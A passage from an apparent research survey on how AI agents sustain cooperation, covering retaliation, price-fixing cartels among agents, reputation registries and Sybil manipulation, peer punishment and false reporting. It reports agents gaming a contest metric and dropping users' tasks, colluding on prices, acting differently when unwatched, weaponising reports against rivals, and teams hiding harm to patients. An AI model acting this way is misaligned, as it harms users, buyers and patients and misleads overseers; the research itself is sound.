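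A truce can also harm an operator. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to see which version of the program ran best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favor Rust. It won, and the losers ended the conflict by giving up the tasks their users had assigned them, though nobody had asked those users.

### How the same threat supports price-fixing

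Retaliation that sustains cooperation between agents can also sustain a cartel. In an experiment in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent chose a quantity each round, and its profit fell as its opponent's quantity rose. The agent had settled at 3.75. When the experimenters made the opponent jump to 5.625, the agent retaliated by going to 5, and when they made the opponent drop to 2.5, it returned to 3.75. Under the paper's profit formula, the two players' combined profit is highest when each chooses 3.75, while each would choose 5 if they competed. If the quantities were goods for sale, the agent would have been punishing its rival for selling too much.

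The payoffs of the data service also apply to two sellers in a cartel, where charging a high price corresponds to keeping to the limit and undercutting corresponds to flooding. The cartel holds if the chance of another round, δ, is at least 0.5. Cartels with more sellers are harder to sustain. Suppose *n* sellers share a profit equally at the high price, and one that undercuts takes all of it for one round, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. The cartel then holds if δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.88 for eight. For agents that change prices many times a day in the same market, δ is far above both thresholds.

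Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a market of this kind. All had the same wholesale cost, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One of them argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a private channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic does not report what happened to any seller that undercut the rest, so the experiment shows how easily agents reach such an arrangement but not how much of its stability came from punishment. The argument about price wars at least suggests that the agents had the threat in mind.

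Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, say that a stable cartel needs a fairly small group that meets repeatedly, members who can spot cheating, and a credible way to punish it. Apart from the small group, honest trading partners need the same things to enforce a fair bargain. They also cite simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), in which simple learning programs came to charge more than competitive prices without communicating, a form of tacit collusion that leaves no agreement for anyone to find.

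A public board helps an injured party see that its partner has broken a deal, but it also helps colluding sellers see that one of them has cut prices. Idowu and colleagues describe the same effect in auctions. When bidding is open, cartel members can signal to each other and immediately punish a member who bids against them. Sealed bids let a member do so without immediate detection, so specialists in competition policy often recommend them.

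Buyers pay the higher prices that a cartel sets, but they have little means of retaliating. A buyer's agent can leave one seller that overcharges, but it has no better option when all the sellers charge exactly the same price. Only the sellers can punish one another, and they do so to enforce the cartel's price. Someone outside the cartel has to break it up, through competition law or an enforcement system like the one *Institutional AI* proposes.

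## Reputation among future partners

When a buyer's agent leaves a dishonest seller, the seller loses only one customer. The loss becomes serious when other customers hear what happened and stay away too.

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes reputation as a loop. An agent acts, and those who see the act pass on their judgments, which build up into a record under the agent's name. Strangers consult the record before deciding whether to deal with the agent and how much to entrust to it. Good conduct then brings in work and bad conduct drives it away, which gives the agent or its operator a reason to behave. A record that steers buyers away from a bad agent protects them even if the agent never improves, but it deters bad conduct only if the prospect of gaining or losing work influences the agent or its operator.

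### How many partners have to know

Suppose the agents on the shared data service now meet a different partner every time. An agent that keeps to the limit loses 1 point, whatever its partner does, and its partner gains 2. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, study exchanges of this kind, in which A helps B, and C later helps A because A helped B. They call the helper's cost *c* and the recipient's benefit *b*.

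Let every agent keep to the limit unless it knows that its partner has a record of flooding, and let *q* be the chance that it knows. An agent that always keeps to the limit earns 2 per meeting. An agent that always floods earns 3 from a partner that doesn't know its record and 1 from a partner that does, or 3 − 2*q* on average. Restraint pays if 2 > 3 − 2*q*, so *q* must exceed 0.5. At *q* = 0.4 the flooder earns 2.2 and comes out ahead, while at *q* = 0.6 it earns 1.8. The general condition is

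*q* > *c*/*b*

It goes back to *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998), an earlier paper by the same two researchers.

This calculation leaves out the flooder's first meeting, when it has no bad record yet. If δ is the chance that an agent has another meeting after the present one, the product δ*q* must exceed *c*/*b*. When everyone knows every record, δ must exceed 0.5, the same threshold as for grim trigger between two agents. But here the next meeting can be with any agent, so a seller that expects thousands of customers easily exceeds the threshold even if it sees each one only once.

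A record that lists only what an agent did doesn't show whether the act was justified. If C floods the service because its partner is a known flooder, C has carried out the punishment on which the arrangement depends, but its own record now shows a flood. Nowak and Sigmund report that only eight of the possible rules for judging conduct both sustain cooperation and resist invasion by other strategies. All eight distinguish justified from unjustified defection. To apply such a rule, an observer needs the record of C's partner, and then the records of that partner's partners (*CoopEval* calls this higher-order information). Software can look up this chain of records far more easily than a villager can.

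The observers also have to agree on each agent's reputation. Occasional misjudgments do little harm when reputations are shared, but if each agent keeps its own list, a punishment that looks justified to one looks like an offense to another, and errors can undermine cooperation.

### Reputation among language models

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests the reputation system RepuNet on 20 agents running GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent wrote an assessment of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and decided whether to keep their link. It could also gossip about the partner to others. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, chose whether to join an energy-saving program, and traded as investors and trustees who could break their promises. The table gives the cooperation rate in the last five rounds, averaged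 over five runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy program | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reputation only | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip only | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

In the energy program, cooperation was 0.19 without RepuNet and 0.85 with it. The agents without RepuNet also had a changing network of links but lacked a lasting assessment of each partner, so the freedom to cut ties doesn't explain the gain. Adding gossip to these assessments raised cooperation by only a few points. In a group of 20, many agents presumably meet more than once, so part of the effect may be ordinary bilateral retaliation, aided by better memory. Some of the agents also had instructions to put the group first.

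*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that were instructed to serve only themselves and never met the same partner twice, so neither instructions to cooperate nor the prospect of meeting again could explain any help they gave. In each pair, one agent could give up some of its own payoff to help the other, which then posted a public message about what had happened. Without the messages, four reasoning models never helped anyone. With them, the share of encounters in which they helped ranged from 69% for Qwen3-235B to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode.

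These models helped because it benefited them. When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to help despite the messages, and they generally helped more when future rewards counted for more. Zhu and colleagues also prove that universal refusal remains an equilibrium even with gossip, so a public channel makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. When the agents could post only a 1 or a 0 instead of words, cooperation fell sharply unless they shared a convention for what the digits meant, and several models did worse even with the convention.

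About 90% of the gossip in Ren and colleagues' energy program was positive. Ratings on human platforms are also mostly positive. Hu and colleagues cite research that found near-top ratings for about 95% of Airbnb listings, and other work that attributes much of the rise in online ratings to laxer standards rather than better service. Fear of reprisal may contribute. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) mentions that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback, apparently because they expected to receive it in return. After a mix-up, one buyer received a check for more than the purchase price and a request not to post a negative comment. This inflation lowers *q*, since a stranger can read every record and still not know which sellers cheat.

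### New names and invented reviewers

A bad record hurts an agent only if it keeps the same identity. In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, Feldman and Chuang use the term "whitewashing" for when a user abandons an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one.

Friedman and Resnick analyzed a large population whose members meet at random, play a prisoner's dilemma and can change names for free. Any newcomer may be an old offender, so established players impose dues on newcomers. On the data service, established agents could flood at every newcomer's first meeting while the newcomer has to keep to the limit, so the newcomer earns 0 instead of 2. An established agent that floods out of turn gains 1 now, but if it takes a new name it loses 2 at its next meeting. It therefore gains nothing by flooding and changing its name as long as δ is at least 0.5.

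But honest newcomers pay the same dues, which are partly wasted because the two agents earn 3 between them instead of 4. If agents instead trusted newcomers and all defected forever after anyone's first breach, nobody would have a reason to commit one, but a single malicious player or mistake would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick proved that once mistakes or malice occur, even rarely, no equilibrium sustains substantially more cooperation than dues do. Among AI agents, dues are worst for the short-lived ones, because an agent created for one task pays them and never gets anything back.

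An entry fee lets others trust newcomers at once, but it keeps out those who would gain little from joining. Friedman and Resnick also propose a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A certificate provider would give each person one identifier per marketplace, without linking it to their real name. Among AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the operator, since an agent can be copied any number of times.

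One party can also hold many names at once and have them praise each other, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Hu and colleagues cite two formal results about these attacks. John Douceur showed in 2002 that they are always possible without a central authority to limit identities. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric, nontrivial score can resist them. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the raters are, and nontrivial if the ratings affect it.

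An attacker can invent a counterpart for every agent in the market and have the counterparts rate each other just as the originals do. The counterpart of the best-rated agent then has the same pattern of ratings as the original, so a symmetric formula has to give it the same score. To prevent this, a formula must trust some raters more than others from the start, and somebody has to choose which ones.

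### A public registry in its first months

ERC-8004 is a standard for agent registries on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls. One registry gives each agent an identifier, and another stores ratings. Anyone can register an agent, and any account can rate it except those of its owner and authorized operators. These two registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026, but a third, for independent checks of an agent's work, had no confirmed launch on the main networks by May. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13.

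| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers in suspected coordinated groups | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those reviewers' ratings are out | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
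| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The suspected groups consist of reviewers whose accounts got their first funds from a common source. The shared funding is circumstantial evidence, but the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents. Manipulation takes little effort because the median agent needs only one more top rating to pass 90. An attacker can also ruin a score, since the contract accepts almost any number as a rating. One rating of about −155,000 would bring the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to zero, even though it had 1,552 ratings.

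The standard includes a warning against relying on the raw average. It leaves the filtering of reviewers to outside services, which had yet to emerge, according to Xiong and colleagues. The stakes were also small. The median agent on Base had received about 70 cents in payments, though that was still 259 times the cost of manipulating a score there. The study did not look for buyers who had lost money.

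Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average rating with the median, tying each rating to a payment or task, and capping the influence of each source of funds. An attacker needs about half of all ratings to control a median. Proof of payment would help less than it seems to, because an attacker can pay its own accounts.

The market has kept growing, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets had more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026. The paper proposes a system that limits how much a buyer can lose to a false reputation. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to agents it knows, and the system approves a payment only if a chain of such links between buyer and seller has enough trust left to cover it. The payment ties up that trust. A good or neutral review releases it, and a bad one uses it up permanently. Honest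 agents that have extended $20 of trust to a group of fraudsters therefore have at most $20 at risk, whether the group has four identities or 10,000.

This system avoids Cheng and Friedman's result because some links count for more than others. Trust starts from agents that the founders choose, and a new seller pays a fee for its first link from one of them, the kind of entry fee Friedman and Resnick discuss. In tests with real Ethereum data and simulated attacks, the limit held against 10,000 fake identities. But approving a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, which is a lot in a market where the median agent has earned 70 cents.

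### Can an agent have a reputation at all?

Unique names and honest reviews would not satisfy Hu and colleagues. They argue that an agent's name doesn't pick out anything whose past predicts its future, and they give four reasons. An agent is an assembly of a model, a prompt, tools and a memory, and its operator can swap any of these under the same name. Its persona is adjustable, and it drifts during ordinary conversations. Whatever it learns from a sanction sits in a memory that someone can wipe or edit. Finally, making a copy or starting afresh costs almost nothing. In their view, these features undermine all eight preconditions of reputation:

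| Precondition | Why reputation needs it | What undermines it in agents |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Old ratings must apply to whoever acts next | Swappable parts, copying |
| Costly identity | Offenders must not get a clean slate | Swappable parts, copying |
| Behavioral continuity | Past conduct must predict future conduct | Swappable parts, changing persona |
| Iteration | The same party must come back | Swappable parts, changing persona |
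| Observability | Others must see or hear of typical conduct | Different behavior when nobody is watching |
| Memory | Both the agent and the community must remember | Erasable memory, copying |
| Sanction sensitivity | A bad name must hurt | Erasable memory, copying |
| Social learning | Others must learn from the offender's fate | Erasable memory, copying |

This makes several frauds possible. An operator can earn a good record with a careful model, then switch to a cheaper one, or clone a trusted agent and modify the copy. It can also have an agent complete thousands of small honest deals within hours, then cheat on a large one.

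The argument is strongest on identity and continuity. ERC-8004 attaches ratings to a blockchain identifier, and the owner can replace everything behind that identifier and keep the ratings. A model upgrade alone can change an agent's behavior greatly, as it did between two OpenAI models in Affonso's games.

Hu and colleagues' argument is weaker on sanctions. They hold that a bad name deters people because exclusion hurts, and that an agent without a body feels no such pain. But the reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment never helped when nobody would hear of it and usually helped when everybody would. Having a goal and being able to work out the consequences of a bad name was enough for them to respond to reputation. The operator of an agent with a bad name also loses customers, even if someone wipes the agent's memory. Hu and colleagues respond to RepuNet's success by pointing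 out, correctly, that its agents had fixed identities, stable configurations and no adversaries. The dispute is therefore a practical one about whether an open market can supply the same conditions.

### Operators, stakes and certificates

The most direct way to supply them is to keep the record in the operator's name. All copies and versions of an agent then share one record, and the operator remembers, plans ahead and minds losing money. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services, but object that long chains of delegation will leave operators with the blame for decisions they barely controlled, and that some agents have no operator. The objection about blame is not decisive, because reputation doesn't depend on fault. A restaurant loses customers over a cook's mistake even if the owner was away. Buyers can decline to deal with agents that have no operator.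 A more practical weakness is that one score for an operator with thousands of agents can hide a few bad ones. The operator can also start a new company, although that costs more than a new account on a blockchain.

A stake helps when an agent has no record yet, just as a deposit can replace the threat of lost future trade, and it works whichever model is operating under the agent's name. Hu and colleagues concede that a large enough deposit could make fake identities unprofitable, but object that this replaces reputation with economic regulation. It does, but a buyer who gets compensated has little reason to care. The main limits are that a deposit covers losses only up to its own size and that small operators may not be able to afford one.

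Hu and colleagues favor certification as a way to address swapped parts. A cryptographic proof would tie an agent's record to a particular model, prompt, set of tools and memory, and any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the record. They acknowledge that it is hard to decide how fine-grained the proof should be. An agent's memory changes with every deal, so a strict rule would erase the record each time. A rule that ignored memory would miss tampering, and in one attack they cite, ordinary queries planted false memories in agents with a 98.2% success rate. Resets would also give operators a reason to put off security fixes. And a certificate shows only which software is running, so a buyer still needs evidence of how that software behaves.

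Hu and colleagues conclude that agents need constant monitoring and automatic intervention instead of ratings. But a buyer in an open market usually can't monitor a stranger's agent. Until someone can, the operator's record, backed by a deposit for large deals, is probably the best information the buyer can get.

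## Peer reporting and peer punishment

A buyer that refuses to deal with an agent with a bad record protects itself and gives up little. By contrast, an agent that punishes or reports an offender takes on the work and the risk, while many others share the benefit. For example, if one of a hundred users floods a data service, another user could collect the evidence and report it, but this takes computing time and may provoke the offender. The other users would get a faster service without doing anything, so each user would rather leave the reporting to someone else.

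Agents that keep a rule but leave its enforcement to others are second-order free riders. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) explains how they can undermine cooperation. While nobody breaks the rule, agents that would punish a breach and agents that never would do equally well, so nothing stops the lenient ones from becoming common. Once they are common, agents can again gain by breaking the rule.

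### What punishment costs people

Economists study this problem with the public goods game. In a standard version, based on work by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, four people get 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every member, so it returns 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it. If all four give everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. If one gives nothing and the other three give everything, that person ends up with 44 and the others with 24. The players then see what everyone gave and can pay 1 token to take 3 from another player.

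The free rider gained 12 tokens, so four of these punishment points cancel the gain. If the free rider then contributes fully, each of the other three earns 8 more tokens per round, and even one who paid for all four points comes out ahead after a single round. But the other two get their 8 tokens without paying, so each of the three has a reason to wait for another to punish. If the group breaks up after every round, the punisher gets nothing back.

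Many people punish anyway. In Fehr and Gächter's 2000 experiment, groups of strangers who changed partners every round gave an average of 3.7 tokens when they could not punish each other and 11.5 when they could.

Higher contributions don't always leave the group richer. Each punishment point destroys 4 tokens, and each extra token contributed to the project creates only 0.6, so a point has to raise contributions by almost 7 tokens for the group to break even. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay and Rand, 2025) tested 360 versions of the game on 7,100 people. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged across versions from a 43% gain to a 44% loss.

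### Punishing the cooperators

Players can also punish people who did nothing wrong. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same ten-round game in fixed groups with 1,120 students in 16 cities. The table gives the average contribution, out of 20 tokens, in six of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
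| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, punishment made no significant difference. Students in every city punished free riders, but the cities differed much more in antisocial punishment, or punishing someone who gave as much as the punisher or more. In some cities, high contributors fared as badly as low ones. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

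Revenge partly explains antisocial punishment, the punishment of people who cooperate. The students did not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects, and students who had just lost tokens to punishment spent more on punishing cooperators in the next round. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and more tolerance for tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues mention wanting to come out ahead of the others as another possible motive. Each punishment point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3, so it improves the punisher's relative position whoever the target is. Agents that compete for a fixed number of customers have this motive because their task rewards doing better than the others.

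The harm depends on how individual contributions combine. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) found the same damage in Southern Europe when contributions were added together. But when the lowest contribution determined the group's result, punishment worked well and people used it less. A team of agents whose product fails if any one part fails resembles this second game more than a market does.

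### Punishing the punisher

Anyone who knows who punished them can retaliate directly. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, Nikiforakis (2004) added a stage in which players learned how many punishment points each of the others had given them and could pay to retaliate. Among strangers, contributions averaged 3.6 tokens without punishment and 5.0 with punishment and counter-punishment. The 5.0 is based on the three session averages (the paper's summary gives 3.77, which doesn't match them). Fehr and Gächter had found a much higher average, 11.5, with punishment alone. With counter-punishment, the average had fallen to 3.1 by the last round.

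The sessions were small, with 36 people in all, but the published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), reached the same conclusion. About a quarter of punishments drew retaliation, which made cooperators less willing to punish free riders. Cooperation broke down, and these groups earned less than groups that could not punish.

Talking may help. In a similar game with fixed identities, Andrighetto and colleagues found that groups that could communicate contributed and earned more, whether or not players could retaliate.

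### Language models as punishers

Vallinder and Hughes ran an early test on language models in 2024. Twelve agents met in random pairs, and one agent in each pair could give up some of its resources so that the other received twice that amount. After each game, the richer half survived and passed on its strategies to new agents, for ten generations. In one condition, an agent could also spend some of its resources to destroy twice that amount of its partner's.

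The option to punish raised the average wealth of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, lowered that of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents considerably and changed little for GPT-4o. The Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and the Claude agents in only 0.06%, so if punishment helped the Claude agents, it was almost entirely as a threat. Chance may explain part of their gain, because each model had only five runs and results differed widely between runs. Newer models have long since replaced all three.

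*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would choose to join a system of enforcement. Seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent chose either a group without sanctions or one whose members could reward or punish each other. Rewarding another member cost 1 token and gave them 1, while punishing them cost 1 and took 3 from them. The human figures come from the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues (2006) on which the design is based.

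| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | near 0% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
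| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |

The models trained to reason before answering, from o1-mini down, contributed less, and most of them often avoided the sanctioning group. In its written reasoning, o1-mini argued that giving nothing was the best strategy where nobody could impose sanctions. However, o3-mini at medium effort always chose the sanctioning group. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from single runs. These models are old, so the table doesn't show how current reasoning models behave.

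The successful models hardly punished anyone. Llama-3.3-70B gave about 17 rewards for each punishment, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. Since every agent in a group ran on the same model, the Llama agents never faced a determined free rider, and the experiment did not test whether they would have punished one enough to make free riding unprofitable. In a group of seven, an agent that gives nothing instead of everything gains about 15 tokens, so the others would have to assign it at least six punishment points to cancel that gain.

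### When any report removes an agent

Peers can report an offender instead of punishing it themselves. Reporting is cheap and lets a platform impose the penalty, but a false report is cheap too. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied what happens when half the agents are inclined to break the rules. They built three competitive environments, each with 15 rounds and written rules adapted from real policies:

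- In the marketing environment, 16 to 64 agents advertise products, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like best. The rules prohibit deceptive claims, among other things.
- In the chatbot environment, agents answer the same user request in pairs, and five simulated users pick the winner. The rules cover harmful content, privacy and accuracy.
- In the fishing environment, 4 to 20 agents share a lake with 3,000 fish, which regrow more slowly when few are left. The rules require sustainable fishing and honest reports of catches.

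All agents ran on the same open model, Qwen3-Next-80B. In the main test, the norm-breaking half had extra training on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. The compliant half had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. Any agent could report any other, and an agent reported even once was removed for the rest of the game and earned no further rewards.

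The agents trained on bad material broke the rules more often, as expected. In the marketing and chatbot environments they also filed many false reports, without being trained or told to, and the platform removed compliant agents almost as fast as offenders. Some of the agents trained on bad material wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor, but no compliant agent wrote this. Ye and Steinhardt found similar results with another model, GPT-OSS-120B.

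In the fishing environment, the same agents filed mostly accurate reports because a fishing agent gains most from the removal of one that takes too many fish, whereas a marketing agent gains from the removal of any rival, honest or not. Instructions to win at all costs overrode this incentive. When the norm-breaking agents had those instructions in their prompt but no special training, they reported so indiscriminately that most agents in the fishing environment were gone within three rounds.

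### A reliability score for reporters

An obvious fix is to check reports. Ye and Steinhardt had a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, compare the accused agent's last three rounds of actions with the rules, and removed the agent only if the model found a clear violation. This helped, but an agent whose false report was rejected could file another in the next round without penalty. They then tried removing any agent whose report was rejected. That deters lying, but it also removes honest agents that make a mistake or whose accurate reports the model wrongly rejects.

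Their best overall solution keeps a reliability score for each reporter. If *v* is the number of an agent's reports that the checker has confirmed and *f* the number it has rejected, the score is

reliability = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*))

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. When an agent reports another, its reliability is added to the accused agent's suspicion score, and the checker examines the case only when that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. After one rejected report, an agent's reliability falls to 1/3, so it takes two reports from agents at that level to trigger a check. Reliability falls to 1/6 after two rejections and to about 0.1 after three. An agent that makes false reports loses influence but is never removed for them.

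The penalties escalate to stop agents from hiding lies among true reports. With a simpler score that counts confirmed and rejected reports equally, an agent can make up for each lie with two true reports, so 100 of its 300 reports can be false without its reliability ever falling below 2/3. Under the escalating formula, it needs six true reports to make up for one lie, 18 for two and 36 for three, so only nine of the 300 can be false.

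When catching offenders at the same rate, Ye and Steinhardt's best rule removed compliant agents at half the rate of the naive rule, which removes any agent that is reported. The table compares how well all five rules separate offenders from compliant agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. "Trained" refers to the agents with bad training data, and "told" refers to agents explicitly instructed to use reports as a weapon.

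| | Marketing, trained | Chatbot, trained | Fishing, trained | Marketing, told | Chatbot, told | Fishing, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Simple reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
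| Escalating reliability score | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

The escalating score ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and attacker that Ye and Steinhardt tested. It did less well against agents explicitly told to abuse reports. Those agents lied so often that removing false reporters eliminated most of them, whereas the escalating score left them in the game until someone else reported them. The simple score did better in the fishing environment with trained agents, who mostly told the truth anyway. Checking every report did best in the marketing and chatbot environments against agents told only to win at all costs. Small differences mean little, however, because in one setting with four runs each, changing the size of the penalty moved the result between 3.13 and 6.61 with no clear pattern.

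Over longer periods, the formula would also silence honest agents. The reliability of any reporter with a constant error rate, however low, eventually falls toward zero. An agent that is wrong once in every 20 reports would drop below its starting score at its sixth mistake, after 120 reports. The experiment lasted only 15 rounds, which was probably too short for this to matter much. A platform could let old mistakes expire, but that would also help liars that space out their false reports.

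### Getting peers to report honestly

Ye and Steinhardt's agents could choose whether to report violations, and many violations may have gone unreported. In the simulated town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied, agents reported only about one crime in three. Halpern, Kash and Logan propose paying agents to monitor each other. The money comes from fees for using the platform rather than from fines, because an offender can leave without paying a fine and return under a new name. They show that this can lead to perfect monitoring and no violations in some cases.

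A bonus for reporting can also reward lies, so how well it works depends on the checker's accuracy. Suppose a report costs 1 point to prepare, removing a rival is worth 20 points to a liar, and the platform pays a bonus for each confirmed report and charges a fine for each rejected one. If the checker confirms 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones, a bonus of 2 and a fine of 3 make honest reports profitable and false ones unprofitable. If it confirms 60% of true reports and 40% of false ones, the bonus has to exceed 17 and the fine has to exceed 23 to achieve the same result. Honest agents would then risk a large loss with every report, and many operators might tell their agents to stay silent.

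Sometimes no checker can verify what happened, for example if two agents made a deal in an unrecorded conversation. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) analyzes rewards based on how well an agent's report predicts what other agents report at the same moment. Suppose an agent that saw a violation expects an 80% chance that another witness will report it, and an agent that saw none expects a 10% chance. Under a standard quadratic scoring rule, lying then lowers the expected score by (0.8 − 0.1)², or 0.49. If a lie is worth 10 points, the platform has to multiply the score by more than 20 to make honesty the better choice. This works only if the other witnesses report honestly, because agents that agree on a false accusation would match each other's reports and collect the reward.

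Reporters also need protection, as Nikiforakis's experiments suggest. Ye and Steinhardt's platform never told agents who had reported them, so their results don't show how well a reliability score works when offenders can retaliate. Hiding reporters' names helps less when few agents could have seen the breach, and in a deal between two agents, the offender knows who complained. Even in large groups, offenders may take revenge on the agents they most suspect of reporting them, as students in Herrmann and colleagues' experiments apparently did. A platform can reduce the danger by treating an attack on a suspected reporter as a separate offense, or by looking for breaches itself so that a penalty doesn't always mean that someone reported the offender.

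Each of these remedies relies on someone other than the peers to check the evidence, keep the scores, hide the names or collect the fines. Whoever does this can also abuse the role, as the cheating host of the simulated town did.

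## Rules set by organizations and shared platforms

An organization can check reports and penalize offenders on the peers' behalf, but its powers depend on whether it owns the agents. A firm that owns them all can rewrite their instructions, whereas a platform that connects different owners' agents controls only what they do on the platform. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes these two settings from a third, the open internet, where no organization has authority over all the agents.

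### One owner, many agents

Even when all the agents work for one owner toward one goal, each may leave it to the others to uphold a rule. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when other people are present.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied teams of Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first requirement. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average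 cost would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100, or $1,445. No program could meet both requirements, so whoever wrote it had to decide how many deaths to accept for the sake of the budget.

In one experiment, either a single agent or a team wrote each program. In the teams, a project manager agent divided the work among eight coder agents, which could not message each other. With the model Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. A second task was to recommend news articles from a collection in which the most popular ones were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An owner therefore can't predict how a team will behave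 from tests of a single agent or from the team's behavior on a different task.

Another model read the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. Many coders tested only their own part and never ran the finished program on real data. On average across the models, teams noticed harm to patients in only 27% of their runs. An agent that did notice might leave the problem to a colleague, explain it away or say nothing. Owners usually want an agent to stick to its assignment, and one that rewrites its colleagues' work unasked can also do damage, so these responses are not simply bad behavior.

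Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. The table shows how many points each change added to the team's safety score, averaged over the five models. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Compared with the ordinary team | Sepsis | Share of the sepsis gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing | News |
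|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |

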